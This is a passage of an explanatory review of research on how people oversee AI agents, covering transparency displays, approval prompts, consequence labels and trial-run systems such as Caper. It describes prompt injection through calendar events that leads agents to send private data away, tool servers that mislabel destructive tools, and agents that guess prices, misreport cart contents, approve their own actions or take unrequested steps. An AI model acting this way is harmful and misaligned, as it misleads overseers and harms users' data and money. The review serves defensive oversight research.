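In a later experiment, the explanations could be wrong too. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) had 131 students choose between two unmanned vehicles 200 times, with an agent recommending one each time. The better vehicle depended on travel time, fuel use and how easily others could spot it, and on conditions such as rain along the route. The agent was wrong a quarter of the time because it had missed one of these conditions or miscalculated its effect.

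The basic display showed how much weight each factor carried. The fuller one also showed the agent's calculations as bar graphs, including any mistakes. For example, if the agent had overlooked rain, the map would show a rain symbol on the vehicle's path but the graph would not show any rain, so a careful student could spot the mistake. The researchers also put harmless mistakes into some of the correct recommendations, so that students couldn't just reject every recommendation with an error.

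The calculations in the fuller display helped students recognize good advice but hardly helped them catch bad advice. Students accepted 91% of the correct recommendations, up from 86% with the basic display, and rejected 73% of the wrong ones, up from 72%. They also decided about a second faster, felt less burdened and trusted the agent more, so a survey of their opinions alone would have made the display look like a complete success.

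The agent helped the students only modestly, even with the fuller display. During practice, without any recommendation, they had picked the better vehicle about 83% of the time. Their overall accuracy was about the same with the agent and the basic display, and rose to about 87% with the agent and the fuller display.

About half the students also saw a label showing whether the agent was "highly" or "somewhat" confident. The labels were informative, since highly confident recommendations were wrong 10% of the time and somewhat confident ones 40%, but they didn't improve overall performance. Students reasonably relied more on the highly confident recommendations, but as a result they rejected only 64% of the wrong ones, compared with 74% of the wrong recommendations labeled "somewhat confident".

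Tatasciore and colleagues cite other experiments with similar tasks in which fuller displays made people more inclined to agree with the agent. In one, people became worse at telling good recommendations from bad ones.

Recommendations may make reviewers worse at checking the information that comes with them. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025), in *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, gave 142 students the same kind of task with and without recommendations. Students chose more accurately and quickly with a recommendation, but they were less able to tell whether the system's other information was accurate. Approval requests may have the same effect, since a request to do something is also a recommendation to do it. Hiding the agent's proposal until the reviewer has studied the facts might not help much, because the extra information didn't significantly improve the students' choices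 when they had no recommendation.

### One field too many

A display can also contain too much. Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Agent Reasoning Transparency*, studied how the amount of information affects complacency in people who work with an agent. In the convoy experiment that Bhaskara describes, the agent recommended route changes in one of three forms:

1. "Change to convoy path recommended."
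2. The same message, with the reason: "Activity in area: Dense Fog."
3. The same message and reason, with the age of the report: "Time of Report: 1 [h]."

People accepted the fewest bad recommendations with the second form. Adding the age of the report canceled the benefit, perhaps because people couldn't tell what to conclude from it. For example, fog reported an hour ago might have cleared or worsened. Barnes, Chen and Hill (2017), in *Humans and Autonomy*, conclude from the convoy research that short explanations reduced misplaced reliance on the agent and that unnecessary information hurt performance.

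An approval form for a deletion could easily include a field like "Last modified: 3 days ago". This is accurate and easy to display, but most reviewers wouldn't know whether it made the deletion more or less dangerous.

Experiments disagree about whether showing an agent's uncertainty helps. It was the most useful addition for the operators in Mercado's study. In a study of a robot accompanying a squad of soldiers, people understood the robot best when they saw the outcomes it predicted, and adding its uncertainty brought no further improvement.

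Overall, the evidence still favors showing people more than the proposal alone. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) screened 1,575 papers and found 17 suitable experiments, about half of them military. Transparency tended to help people responding to an agent's proposals without adding to their workload, although the effects varied with the task and the display.

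### Errors in a web agent's finished work

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of people checking Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that operates a web browser. The agent records its plan, actions and screenshots in a trace, which also includes summaries of groups of steps. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company who had used agents before.

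In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once. They had the agent add a Hawaiian pizza to a restaurant order, list every tuna appetizer on a recipe website, and work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. They could edit the agent's plan, take over the browser and try again, but 16 of the 31 completed attempts still ended with a wrong result.

Ten of the 16 were aquarium calculations. In six cases the agent couldn't find the child's ticket price and used an estimate. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, whose residents pay a different price, and only two participants noticed this assumption. In the one failed pizza order, the agent had added three items to the cart according to the trace. The participant believed this, but the cart held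 only two items.

Most participants complained that the trace was long and repetitive. Some noticed a problem but disregarded it. One, for example, saw that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website, said this somewhat defeated the purpose, and decided to trust it anyway.

### Flowchart, citations or specification

The researchers then prepared three shorter displays by hand. Twelve people, eight of them from the first study, used all three to judge whether finished answers were correct.

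The flowchart showed the agent's main actions as boxes joined by arrows. The citation display was a short written justification with underlined phrases that opened the relevant screenshots. The specification display listed the requirements for a correct answer, with a check mark beside each one the agent had apparently met, followed by the agent's assumptions. For a question about the cost of museum membership, one assumption was that the family would bring no guests.

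| Display | Wrong answers caught | Right answers accepted | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

This ranking is only suggestive, because each display had its own three questions (two with wrong answers and one with a right answer), and the flowchart's questions may have been harder. People using the specification also took longer and consulted the full trace more often, because a list of requirements didn't show them how the agent had reached its answer.

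On average, participants liked the specification best and the full trace least. But when some of them ranked the displays by how well they supported checking, the full trace came first, so people apparently want the details available even when they don't enjoy reading them.

### Faster and more confident

For the third study, the researchers combined the specification with the full trace. Each requirement had a green check mark if the agent had met it, a red X if the evidence contradicted it, and a yellow question mark if its status was unknown. Users could click a requirement or an assumption to jump to the relevant text and screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary trace. Half the answers were wrong, and participants had about five minutes per answer.

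Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report the differences as Hedges' g, which expresses the gap between two averages in standard deviations, a measure of how much individual scores vary. For two separate sets of scores, it is

g = J × (M₁ − M₂) ÷ s,

where M₁ and M₂ are the averages, s is the pooled standard deviation, and J is a correction slightly below 1 that matters mainly in small samples. For example, participants who missed an error rated their confidence at 4.82 out of 7 with the new interface and 3.64 with the ordinary trace. The gap of 1.18 points is about 0.88 standard deviations, and the correction brings it down to roughly the published value of 0.85. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

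| Measure | Ordinary trace | New interface | Hedges' g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 73% | 77% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Time taken when catching an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Confidence when missing an error | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

The rise from 73% to 77% amounts to two more correct judgments out of 48, neither of which involved catching an error. The published averages for each kind of answer imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface, but rejected two correct answers with the ordinary trace and none with the new interface.

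The change in confidence is more worrying. With the ordinary trace, people were much less sure of the wrong answers they accepted (3.64) than of the right ones (5.05). A cautious user could have taken that doubt as a reason to check again. With the new interface, the ratings were 4.82 for wrong answers and 4.71 for right ones, so low confidence was no longer a sign that an answer might be wrong.

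These results are all uncertain. The interval for time is consistent with no improvement, and the interval for confidence barely excludes zero. That calculation also treats the 22 missed errors as independent, although they came from at most 12 people, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

### How a sensible process hides a wrong answer

When participants in the second study accepted a wrong answer, their most prominent reason was that the agent's process seemed reasonable. One wrote that the steps "seem logical, so I would believe it is correct." Others were reassured simply because the display offered evidence.

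The aquarium task shows why this is a poor test. A sensible person would look up the price of a day ticket, multiply it by the number of visits and family members, and subtract the price of the passes. The agent could follow this process with a made-up price for a child's ticket and get the wrong answer. In a summary of the process, "find ticket prices" looks the same whether the agent found the price or guessed it.

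Participants also tended to check whatever was easiest. In the third study, nine of the 12 concentrated on details such as the arithmetic, and participants often missed an error elsewhere. Arithmetic is seldom where an agent goes wrong in a task like this, but a correct sum makes the rest of the work look more trustworthy.

The green check marks may have made matters worse. A requirement got a check mark if the agent claimed in its trace to have met it, even when it hadn't. The researchers suspect that the marks raised people's confidence, though the experiment can't separate their effect from that of the rest of the interface.

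A developer could make the same mistake with a plan to build the website, copy it to the server and confirm that the home page loads. Each step is sensible, but the home page will still load after the copy deletes the photographs. A more useful entry would be "Assumes that the server has no files missing from the laptop", because the developer may know that this is false. Half the participants in the second study praised the list of assumptions, and two used it to find errors.

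But an agent can list only the assumptions it recognizes. Two participants in the third study reasonably became suspicious when the list was short or empty. Other participants pointed out that they could check the facts on the screen but not whether the agent had missed a better source.

### Why the two sets of results differ

Mercado's operators had a much easier kind of decision. They knew they were choosing between Plan A and Plan B, so a doubt about one was a reason to choose the other. Somebody checking an aquarium calculation has no second answer to compare it with, and has to find the error or redo the work. Barnes, Lakhmani and colleagues (2019), in *Issues in Human‒Agent Communication*, acknowledge that the Army's experiments used decisions that didn't depend on earlier ones. In a web task, though, one wrong number early on can make everything after it wrong.

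People in the vehicle experiments also had more chance to become good at their task. Tatasciore's students watched a 20-minute lesson, practiced choosing vehicles themselves, and then learned after each of 200 decisions whether they had been right. Magentic-UI's users had a brief demonstration and judged only four answers with the new interface, which many found hard to learn. A reviewer who uses the same form every day might eventually do better, unless habituation sets in first.

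Training can't be the whole explanation, because Tatasciore's students didn't catch more wrong recommendations with the fuller display either. The accuracy of the supporting information may matter more. The catch rate rose in Mercado's experiment, where that information was always true, but not in the other two, where the displays repeated the agent's mistakes. This is only a guess, because the experiments differ in many other ways. Researchers could easily test it by giving two groups the same form, filled in from the agent's account for one group and from independent records for the other.

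The Microsoft result may also be partly due to chance. With 12 people, the interval for accuracy runs from a medium-sized decline to a large improvement, so the study can't rule out a substantial benefit. Participants could also use the web freely with both interfaces, and many did the task themselves, which they would be unlikely to do every day. This would have hidden some of the difference between the displays.

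Designers could borrow the known alternative from the Army's experiments. For the `rsync` command, the harness could offer a choice between Plan A, which deletes files that are only on the server, and Plan B, which leaves them there, instead of asking for a yes or no. The developer would then have to think about whether to delete those files. But if the agent chose both plans, it could pair a bad proposal with a worse one, so the harness should generate the alternative where it can. For `rsync`, it only has to remove `--delete`.

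## Fixed consequence labels for everyday agent actions

Labeling actions would take much less work than preparing an alternative plan for each one. A harness could sort actions into a few groups, such as spending money, sending or publishing something, deleting something, and reading private information. People who have never seen a shell command understand these words, and one rule about spending could cover every shop and airline that an agent deals with.

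Controlled English still lets an author write new sentences, but a label leaves out all the details. For the `rsync` command, the label "delete" would reveal the deletion that the free-prose request hid, but not that the deleted files might include customers' photographs.

### Four hints about a tool

The Model Context Protocol is a standard way to connect agents to outside tools, such as tools for a calendar or a bank account. A program called a server offers the tools and sends the agent's harness a definition of each one. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a page of the specification, lists the parts of a definition, including a name, a description, a schema for the parameters, and optional annotations about how the tool behaves.

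Four of the annotations are hints with a value of true or false. The schema published by the Model Context Protocol (2025) defines them as follows:

| Hint | Meaning if true | Value if missing |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | The tool does not change its environment | False |
| Destructive | The tool may make destructive changes, not just add things | True |
| Idempotent | Repeating a call with the same parameters has no further effect | False |
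| Open-world | The tool may deal with outside entities, as a web search does | True |

A harness might skip the approval request for a tool marked read-only and show a warning before one marked destructive. These hints suit file operations better than everyday errands. Buying an airport lounge pass and announcing a trip in public would probably get the same values (not read-only, not destructive, open-world), so the hints can't distinguish spending from publishing. Reading someone's bank transactions changes nothing, so a harness that skipped approval for all read-only tools would let an agent do it without approval.

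The hints also describe a tool, not a particular call. A shell tool can list a folder or erase a disk, so its developer has to mark it as destructive. The hint then doesn't help the harness distinguish one command from another.

Some risks come from a combination of tools. A Model Context Protocol blog post (2026) describes what the programmer Simon Willison calls the lethal trifecta, in which an agent can read private data, sees content from strangers and can send messages out. A stranger can then hide instructions in a calendar event, and the agent may follow them and send the private data away. Whether a tool that searches email is safe therefore depends on the other tools in the session, which its own annotations don't cover.

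The specification requires harnesses to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. A server could falsely mark a tool as read-only and use it to delete files. When developers first discussed the annotations, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked how a harness could use a hint it couldn't trust. The eventual compromise left the weight given to the hints up to each harness. Most harnesses trust any server the user has installed, which is a low standard.

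The cautious defaults limit the damage. A harness that ignores an unknown server's annotations should assume that the tool is dangerous, which leads to extra approval requests. These could be a serious problem, because many servers supply no annotations and reviewers become habituated to frequent requests.

The specification also advises harnesses to ask the user to confirm sensitive operations and to show the user a tool's inputs before sending them. It doesn't prescribe wording or layout for the request. According to the Model Context Protocol blog, no harness showed the annotations in its approval prompts as of March 2026. Developers had proposed several new annotations, including labels for secrets and sensitive data, but Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists no change to the annotations in the July revision.

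### What agent products show and let users set

Claude Code's approval prompt for a shell command has no field for the kind of consequence. The settings of other products are rarely organized by consequence either. Michael and Roesner examined five of them in May and June 2026:

| Agent | What the user could control | What happened in use |
|---|---|---|
| Claude chatbot | "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked" for each permission | Under "Needs approval", a model sometimes approved the action itself |
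| Claude Cowork | Permission to read or delete files in a folder | The user could not withdraw a permission from a session |
| ChatGPT, chat mode | Approval or refusal of each action that needed permission | Users could not approve anything in advance |
| ChatGPT, agent mode | Nothing in its remote browser | The agent opened Gmail without asking |
| Codex | Whether a model reviews actions automatically | The choice applied to every tool in the session |

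Cowork's request to delete files comes closest to a consequence label, but it covers only one folder. None of these settings would let someone set a single spending rule for all the services an agent uses. The products may have changed since the tests.

A short list of choices can also mislead people about what they have chosen. Michael and Roesner found that the chatbot's users could rule out automatic approval only by blocking the tool entirely, even though the label "Needs approval" suggests that a person will decide.

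### Labeling 120 tools

Yan tested whether people and a language model could label tools by their consequences. The full scheme has three parts:

- The action type says what a tool can do, such as read, create, modify, delete, send, spend or execute. A tool can have several.
- Data sensitivity records whether the tool handles health, financial, location or identity data, or personal messages.
- Externality records whether the effects stay in the user's own environment or reach other people, money or the physical world.

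Keeping the first two separate solves the problem with bank transactions, because the scheme can describe the same tool as both a read and financial.

Yan collected 538 tools from 36 servers and chose 120 of them, including many that were ambiguous or high-stakes. Three people labeled each tool independently. Their agreement was 0.88 for action type and 0.89 for the other two parts, on scales where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The labelers saw each tool's name, description and schema but did not run it or read its code, so this high agreement shows only that people interpret a tool's documentation in the same way.

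Yan then used 20 of the tools to refine the instructions for a language model and tested it on the other 100. The model's main action label agreed with the human one for 90.0% of the tools, but its full set of action labels matched for only 69.0%. The stricter figure matters because secondary labels can be the dangerous ones. Suppose a calendar tool creates events and also emails invitations to the guests. A model that labels it "create" and forgets "send" has the main action right, but a rule against sending messages won't stop the tool. (An unnecessary extra label also counts as a mismatch, and is less serious.)

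Simpler methods did much worse. Searching each tool's name and description for telltale verbs produced the right set of labels for 43.3% of all 120 tools, compared with 72.5% for the model, though the 20 practice tools gave the model an advantage.

To test the effect of the model's mistakes, Yan simulated a "never" rule for each type of action. The rules missed 14% of the tools they should have stopped and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. Sending uncertain cases to the user reduced misses to 11% but raised unnecessary interruptions to 7%. It didn't help more because the model assigned high confidence to most of its mistakes, and only three of the 120 tools fell below the threshold for asking.

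These are shares of tools, not of actions, and the software reuses each stored label, so one wrong label on a popular payment tool could let through every purchase an agent makes with it. The model also labeled ten difficult tools ten times each, and five of them got different action labels from one run to the next. Yan did not test deliberately misleading descriptions, and concludes that the labeling isn't reliable enough to serve as a security boundary by itself.

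### Seven things the user didn't ask for

For an experiment, Yan reduced the scheme to four categories: spend money, send or publish information, delete something, and access private information. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and errands. The assistant took 11 scripted actions that the user's goals required, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport, and seven that were overreach.

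One group approved or denied every action. For the second group, a language model had already reviewed the actions. It had approved eight of the required actions and sent the other ten actions, including all seven cases of overreach, to the participant. The third group began by writing a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of the four categories. Actions outside them ran automatically.

| | Approval of every action | Automated review | User-written rules |
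|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Approval requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Share of overreach requests approved | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Time spent, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After statistical adjustment, the group with rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than the group that approved everything (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1). It also blocked 14.5 points less than the group with automated review, but that difference was no longer reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. The rules saved about seven requests per person but did not reliably save time, because people had to write the rules first. The savings would probably grow over a longer period.

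Participants chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules (81%), "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Most of the rules therefore only postponed the decision until the agent was waiting for an answer, although "ask" looks like a cautious compromise between the other two choices. In the group with rules, 148 overreach actions went ahead, and a participant had personally approved 133 of them.

### Why people approved more

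It is less clear why people with rules approved more of the same requests. The rarity of overreach can't explain it, because overreach made up a larger share of the requests for people with rules (52%) than for people who approved every action (39%).

Counting every overreach action, including those a rule settled automatically, 60% went ahead in the group with rules, against 40% in the group where people had to approve each action. So the results can't be explained by cautious people choosing "never" and dropping out of the approval figures either. Perhaps people who had written rules felt they had already dealt with the danger, but Yan's data can't confirm or rule this out. Participants in all three groups reported feeling in control, so their own impressions would not have revealed the problem.

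Yan at first assigned participants at random, but later recruited people only for the rules group because it was smaller. As a result, 19 of that group's 35 members were not randomly assigned, which complicates the comparison with the group that approved everything. Among the 94 people from the random phase, the rules group still blocked 25.0 points less overreach than the other group, so the later recruits don't explain the result.

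The random phase, however, produced groups of 34, 44 and 16, and assignment with equal odds would rarely be so uneven. More people may have dropped out of the rules condition, and those who finished may have differed from those who left.

The experiment also can't show whether consequence labels make a request easier to judge, because all three groups read the same plain-language descriptions, such as "Add $12 travel insurance to your trip", with the technical tool name hidden behind an icon. The groups differed only in when people decided and which actions reached them. A test of the labels would show one group the raw tool call and another group the same call with its label. Yan also set every label by hand beforehand, so the model's labeling mistakes couldn't affect the results. No participant had real money or files at stake.

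### What a correct label leaves open

The assistant's call to the airport to confirm a flight belongs under "send or publish". So does the reply to a dinner invitation that the user asked it to send. A rule of "allow" for that label permits both actions, and "never" blocks both. The labels correctly describe what an action does, but they don't show whether the user authorized it. That depends on what the user asked for, so the same purchase can be authorized one day and unauthorized the next.

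Salerno and colleagues found that developers' permission decisions depended partly on whether an action fitted the task, and recommend that permission systems separate what an agent is allowed to do from what the user intended.

Participants in Yan's experiment approved the seven overreach actions at very different rates:

| Action | Label | Approval of every action | Automated review | User-written rules |
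|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport | Send or publish | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Post publicly about the trip | Send or publish | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | Spend | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Buy a $25 lounge pass | Spend | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old timesheet | Delete | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | Private information | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Read private messages | Private information | 35% | 43% | 74% |

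The first two actions have the same label, yet people who approved every action were four times as likely to accept the call as the public post. They evidently considered something the label doesn't capture.

Approving the call may not have been a mistake. Nobody had asked for it, but most people may have been glad of it, and approving an action also authorizes it. The main result holds without the call, with people approving 32% of the other overreach requests when they decided everything and 61% when they had written rules.

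The bank transactions are a clearer problem. Before the simulated day, participants answered questions about similar actions, including whether the assistant should look through financial accounts "which you didn't ask it to open". The later request said only that the assistant wanted to read recent bank transactions. Across all the overreach actions that could be matched in this way, participants received 56 requests for actions to which they had earlier answered "never", and they approved 24. They may have changed their minds, but the earlier question also stated that the action was uninvited, while the request left them to work that out.

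The labels may reflect some judgment about what the user wanted. Yan put reading private messages under "private information" but left searching the inbox for trip confirmations outside all four categories. Both expose personal correspondence, and the main difference is that the user had asked for the search. Yan points out that "never" would have blocked all the unwanted access to private information without interfering with the user's tasks, but this is true only because Yan didn't give the inbox search that label.

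"Delete" has a similar weakness, because it covers both moving a promotional email to the trash and permanently erasing a timesheet. A user who forbids "delete" to protect timesheets also stops the agent from trashing promotional emails.

Narrower rules would help with some of this. Yan suggests rules based on the recipient, amount or purpose, so a user could allow airport rides up to $40 and still be asked about insurance. If someone repeatedly approves messages to the same person, the software could propose a rule for that person and ask the user to confirm it, in case the earlier approvals were careless. For actions that can be undone, Yan also suggests a short countdown during which the user can cancel.

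Still, nobody can write a rule for every errand, so some requests need a separate field for authorization. The experiment suggests that software could fill it in. The automated reviewer, which had access to the user's task, sent participants all seven cases of overreach but only three of the 11 required actions. It gave no reasons, though, so participants saw an ordinary description and approved nearly half of the overreach. A field such as "Did you ask for this? No matching request found" might have made them hesitate. The agent shouldn't fill in this field, because it could justify an unrequested action, such as reading someone's bank transactions, by claiming to help them budget.

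## Reports of what a command did in a trial run

A harness can't label a command "delete" or fill in a "Deletes" field unless it knows what the command will do, and the command's text may not reveal that. In an example from *Shall We Approve?*, a user asks a coding agent to remove old build files and compile the project again. The agent proposes this:

```
make clean && make
```

The program `make` follows instructions that each project keeps in a file called a Makefile. The first half of the command runs the instructions listed under "clean", and the second half builds the project, but only if the first half succeeds. In one project, "clean" deletes a folder of build files that the next build will recreate, while in another it deletes the source code and the project's recorded history.

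The request and the command are the same in both projects, so rewording them wouldn't help a reviewer tell the projects apart. The `npm run` commands that players of the browser game often missed have the same problem. Here the reviewer could find the difference by reading the Makefile, but a Makefile can call other scripts, or a compiled program that few people could read. A harness could instead run the command somewhere harmless and record what it does.

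### Snapshot, run, report, decide

*Shall We Approve?* presents Caper, a system that gives every shell command a trial run. The agent works in a container, an isolated environment with its own files and, in this case, no network connection. When the agent proposes a command, Caper takes five steps:

1. It saves a snapshot of the container.
2. It runs the command there and withholds the output from the agent. A tracing program logs the command's system calls, which are its requests to the operating system to open a file, start a process or contact a server.
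3. It compares the files before and after, picks out the important events from the log, and writes a short report.
4. A second language model reads the user's task, the conversation so far, the command and the report. It answers "allow" or "block" and gives a reason.
5. After "allow", Caper keeps the changed files and passes the output to the agent. After "block", it restores the snapshot and tells the agent why, so that the agent can try something safer.

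Caper runs an approved command only once, so the file changes in the report are the ones it keeps. A wallet display bound to the signed data, by contrast, shows only an instruction. Caper adds about half a second for an allowed command and 1.5 seconds for a blocked one, not counting the time the model takes to decide.

The idea is older than AI agents. *Tether* (2026), which describes a similar system, cites research from 2003 and 2006 on trial runs of untrusted software.

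### One report, field by field

In one test, the agent proposed `python3 scripts/check-deps.py`. The script came with the project, and its name suggests that it checks which outside packages the project needs. In plain words, Caper's report contained the following:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Execution | Observed; partly failed |
| Protected file read | `.env`, a file that often holds passwords and keys |
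| Output | 165 bytes, written after the script had read `.env` |
| Network attempts | Three addresses, 16 tries each; failed because there was no network |
| Lasting file changes | None |
| Coverage | 353 facts about files, three processes |
| Changes to file contents | None |

The model blocked the command because reading a password file and contacting outside addresses went beyond a dependency check.

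The entry "none" means that Caper compared the files and found no difference, which a blank would not show. The coverage field shows how much the tracing program recorded, and when Caper shortens a report, it counts the events it left out. Caper also instructs the model not to assume a command is safe just because no network or password event was recorded. A form for human reviewers should likewise say "Deletes: nothing in this trial run" instead of "Deletes: nothing", which is a stronger claim.

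Some entries still need interpretation. Caper connects the output to `.env` because the same process read the file first, but that doesn't prove the output contained a password. The network attempts used port 53, which computers normally use to look up internet addresses. The script may therefore have failed before it tried to contact its real destination, and a reviewer couldn't tell from the report where the data would have gone.

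### Dangerous tasks and their harmless twins

Caper's designers tested it on two sets of tasks. The first came from *SABER* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026). Each of its 716 tasks gives an agent a legitimate request in a project that contains some danger. In some, a project file contains hostile instructions. In others, the agent can choose a needlessly risky method, or a note in the project shows that the request would do harm, for example because the database to be reset is in live use. Scores depend on the agent's actions and their effects on the project. Caper's designers used the 682 tasks that needed only shell commands.

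They built the second set, YoloFS-Ext, from tasks by Zhong and colleagues. In each of its 102 dangerous tasks, the user asks the agent to run a tool that does its job but also deletes or overwrites a file the user never mentioned. The tool may be a readable script, a Makefile, a chain of scripts or a compiled program.

Each dangerous task is paired with a safe task that has the same project, request and command, but whose tool lacks the harmful step. A system that blocks commands because they look suspicious will therefore block both or neither. Refusing to run the safe tool is always a mistake, which avoids arguments about whether a cautious refusal was reasonable.

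Caper's designers compared it with six existing systems, including Claude Code's auto mode and YoloFS, a file system by Zhong and colleagues that shows the agent what each command changed and lets it undo the changes.

| | Harm on SABER | Harm on YoloFS-Ext | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No approval | 19.7% | 71.6% | n/a |
| Claude Code's auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| YoloFS | 21.2% | 35.3% | n/a |
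| Caper | 6.7% | 7.8% | 1.0% |

None of the six had a harm rate below 14.8% on SABER or 35.3% on YoloFS-Ext. Caper's designers had corrected SABER's scoring, which counted some harmless commands as harmful. Caper also had the lowest harm rate under the original scoring, at 9.0% compared with 16.0% for the next best.

The comparison is a little unfair to two of the rivals. Auto mode ran with the same OpenAI model as Caper, not with Anthropic's own classifier. YoloFS holds all file changes until the user reviews them, but the test counted harmful changes that the user could still have rejected.

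The 1.0% also understates how intrusive Caper is. It represents one twin out of 102, and it counts only cases where Caper blocked the command that ran the tool. Caper blocked at least one command in 107 of the 204 tasks, so it must have blocked some command in at least five twins. On SABER, it blocked 24% of all commands, and agents safely completed 48.6% of the tasks, compared with 57.4% without approval.

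### What the reports added

Without the report, the same model blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins. With it, the model blocked 1.0% of them and 84.3% of the harmful commands. If 2% of commands were harmful, about 63% of its blocks would be correct with the report. Without the report the share would be at most 3%, even if the model caught every harmful command. (The true false-block rate with the report could plausibly be as high as 5.3%, which would reduce the 63% to about 25%.)

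The designers also had a model predict each command's effects by reading the files it referred to. With these predictions, only 3.9% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, but the approving model still blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins. So the main advantage of a trial run over a good prediction was that the model approved more harmless commands. This could matter a great deal to human reviewers, because most of the requests they see are harmless.

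Another test removed only the excerpts showing how file contents had changed. Harmful outcomes rose from 7.8% to 13.7%. The increase came entirely from overwritten files, where harmful outcomes rose from three to ten. A list of files makes a deletion obvious, but without the excerpts it shows an overwritten file only as a change in size. The counts are small and each system attempted each task only once, but the result suggests that an "Overwrites" field should show some of the old and new contents.

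Caper helped much less with some kinds of harm than with others. On SABER's information-leak tasks, harm fell from 27.2% without approval to 4.3% with Caper, while auto mode lowered it only to 18.5%. On tasks that risked destroying data, the rate was 14.3% with Caper and 13.0% with auto mode. Perhaps commands that destroy data are often easy to recognize, but it is hard to know whether the user wants the data gone, which neither a "delete" label nor a report of the deletion shows.

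### No person read the reports

A language model made all of Caper's decisions, so the benefit to human reviewers is untested. The results also depended on which model read the reports. With a weaker model, the reports cut false blocks from 53.9% to 4.9%, but harm rose from 25.5% to 33.3%. Tired reviewers might likewise take a detailed report as a reason to approve.

People would also struggle with the amount of text. Caper reduces a typical 62.5-kilobyte log to a 0.9-kilobyte report of roughly 150 words. Reports on 100 commands would still come to about 15,000 words, many of them file paths and error codes. The reports would probably be more useful for the few requests that a classifier passes on to a person.

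Some indirect evidence comes from studies of people. In the small cryptocurrency study by Peng and colleagues, the explanations that helped users catch more attacks were based on records of what each transaction did. *ShellVis* (Horowitz and Heer, 2026) showed seven experienced users what each line of a shell script did to a protected copy of their files. In the demonstration, a script meant to sort photographs into folders by year instead renamed each one to a year, such as "2022", so later photographs overwrote earlier ones. The display showed this before any real photograph was lost.

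All seven users found the tool helpful, and several said it made them more confident. Horowitz and Heer did not measure whether the users caught more mistakes, and the Microsoft studies of web agents show that confidence can rise without an improvement in accuracy.

The twin tasks would work well in an experiment with people. Researchers could show each participant some dangerous tasks and some twins, with or without the report.

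### Older ways to preview a command

Many programs can preview their own effects. `rsync` has a trial mode, and `make -n` prints the commands that `make` would run. `terraform plan` lists what Terraform, a program for managing cloud servers, would create, change or destroy. These previews are convenient, but each covers only one program. For example, if a makefile's `clean` target calls a compiled tool, `make -n` prints the tool's name but not what the tool would delete.

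Three of the seven ShellVis users sometimes put `echo` in front of a risky command, which makes the shell print the command instead of running it. This can reveal a wrong file name, but not an unexpected effect. The Linux tool `try` is more similar to Caper. It runs any command against a temporary layer over the real files, lists the files that changed, and asks whether to keep the changes.

YoloFS saves most of the user's review for the end of a session, when it lists every file the agent added, modified, deleted or renamed. It still asks during the session about access to sensitive files, because reading a password can't be undone. On 112 routine tasks, it needed 0.4 user responses per task, compared with 0.9 for ordinary Claude Code. A script gave those responses and always chose "allow", so the test didn't measure how well people review the changes.

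Someone also has to interpret the list of changes. When Zhong and colleagues gave Claude Code 11 tasks with hidden damage, it noticed and undid the damage in eight. In one of the other three, it saw that a deployment script had deleted the source folder but mistook this for normal behavior.

### Actions that can't be rehearsed

Caper couldn't do a trial run of the `rsync` command from the website example because the customers' photographs are on another computer, which a container without a network can't reach. The report would show a failed connection and no file changes, and a reviewer reassured by the lack of changes would approve the deletion. `rsync`'s own trial mode works much better here because it contacts the server and compares the two folders without changing them.

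Caper's designers suggest allowing connections to approved sites, such as those that supply software packages, or answering other requests with placeholders. But a program may behave differently when it receives a placeholder instead of a real answer. Horowitz and Heer point out that software generally can't simulate a network request, because it can't predict the other computer's response. They propose pausing before the request and showing it to the user, who could then allow it, stop the script, or type in the expected reply so that the trial run can continue. They have not tested this.

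Sending an email is even harder to test in a trial run, because a delivered message can't be taken back. The harness can only show the recipients, text and attachments from the tool call, so the reviewer has to judge a description of the action rather than its effects.

A trial run can't show effects that happen after it ends. If a command schedules a job for next week, the trial run will show the new schedule but not what the job will do. *Tether* deals with a related problem by pausing any background process that outlives its command until the system decides whether to allow it. Neither of Caper's test sets included an attacker who had adapted to the system, so its results may overstate how well it works against such an attacker.

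A faulty trial run can also cause the damage it is supposed to reveal. The ShellVis prototype runs on Apple computers, where it protects a file only if the script gives the file's path relative to the current folder. A script that gives the full path changes the real file.

### Who should write the description

The harness could take the description from the agent or write it from what it observes. In *What You Approve Is What Executes*, Weng (2026) warns that text an agent can influence may mislead a reviewer, and argues that a trusted program outside the agent should write the request. But such a program can't learn enough by reading commands without running them. Weng's prototype, which worked this way, marked 87.0% of 28,798 ordinary commands as impossible to inspect.

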